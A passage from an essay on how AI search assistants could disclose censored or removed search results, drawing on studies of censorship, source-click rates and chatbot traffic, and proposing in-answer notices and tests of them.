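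Removal notices could seriously mislead users, because search engines are more likely to announce removals under published laws, such as the EU's sanctions, than secret ones. If an assistant passed on only the notices it received, users might assume that an answer without a notice came from a complete index, and so trust answers affected by secret removals more than answers that carried a notice.

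### How people react to censorship they can see

People sometimes respond to visible censorship by looking for what is missing. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts estimate that the block led millions of people to get VPNs. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China also blocked, and read political pages they had shown no interest in before.

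Instagram's users could hardly miss the block, because they used the app every day. A reader who has never heard of a protest is unlikely to notice when an assistant omits it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around the country's internet filter and followed them for 18 months. The study had about 1,800 participants, and nearly half of those who got the tool never used it. Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news.

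Some students were also temporarily encouraged to visit foreign news sites, including through quizzes with rewards. They kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed. A notice that results are missing may do little on its own, because it resembles free access without encouragement. A button that searches another index would take less effort than finding a foreign newspaper, but nobody knows how many people would press it.

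### How often people open the sources

A notice inside the list of sources would reach very few people. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center published data on 900 American adults who had let it record their web browsing that March. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Summaries may not have caused the whole drop, because Google shows them for some kinds of questions more than others.

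People say they check sources more often than this. In a six-country survey that the Reuters Institute at Oxford published in October 2025, about a third of those who had recently seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links. The two studies covered different people and measured different things, but a gap this wide suggests that surveys greatly overstate how often users check.

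Even when users rarely click on links, a popular chatbot can send many visits to a site. Espreso, a Ukrainian news site, reports that AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last quarter of 2025. That was a small fraction of the sites' total traffic, and the figure doesn't show how many people saw the links without opening them. Those people could have learned who controlled the sites only from the chatbot's answer.

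### A notice in the answer

An assistant should put important disclosures in the text of the answer, next to the claims they affect. For a question about a protest, it might write: "I searched in Chinese using Bing's China market, which removes some political results. All five pages I found came from state media." This tells the user what the assistant searched and why the sources may agree, without suggesting that every answer is unreliable.

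The assistant would also need a way to say that it doesn't know whether results were removed. If an index provider does not report removals, an accurate notice would be "this search provider does not disclose whether it removes results", whereas "no removals reported" would be misleading. But if the notice appeared under every answer, including recipes and football scores, people would soon stop reading it, as they presumably do with Google's notice about European data protection. It would make more sense to show it only on political subjects or in markets with known removal rules, and to keep the index name and queries in a record that anyone can open.

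Companies could test such notices before adopting them. They could show users answers based on filtered results, with no notice, a general warning or a specific one, and measure how many users search again and how much they trust the answer. The test should also include answers based on complete results. A good notice would lower trust in answers based on filtered results and leave trust in the others mostly unchanged.
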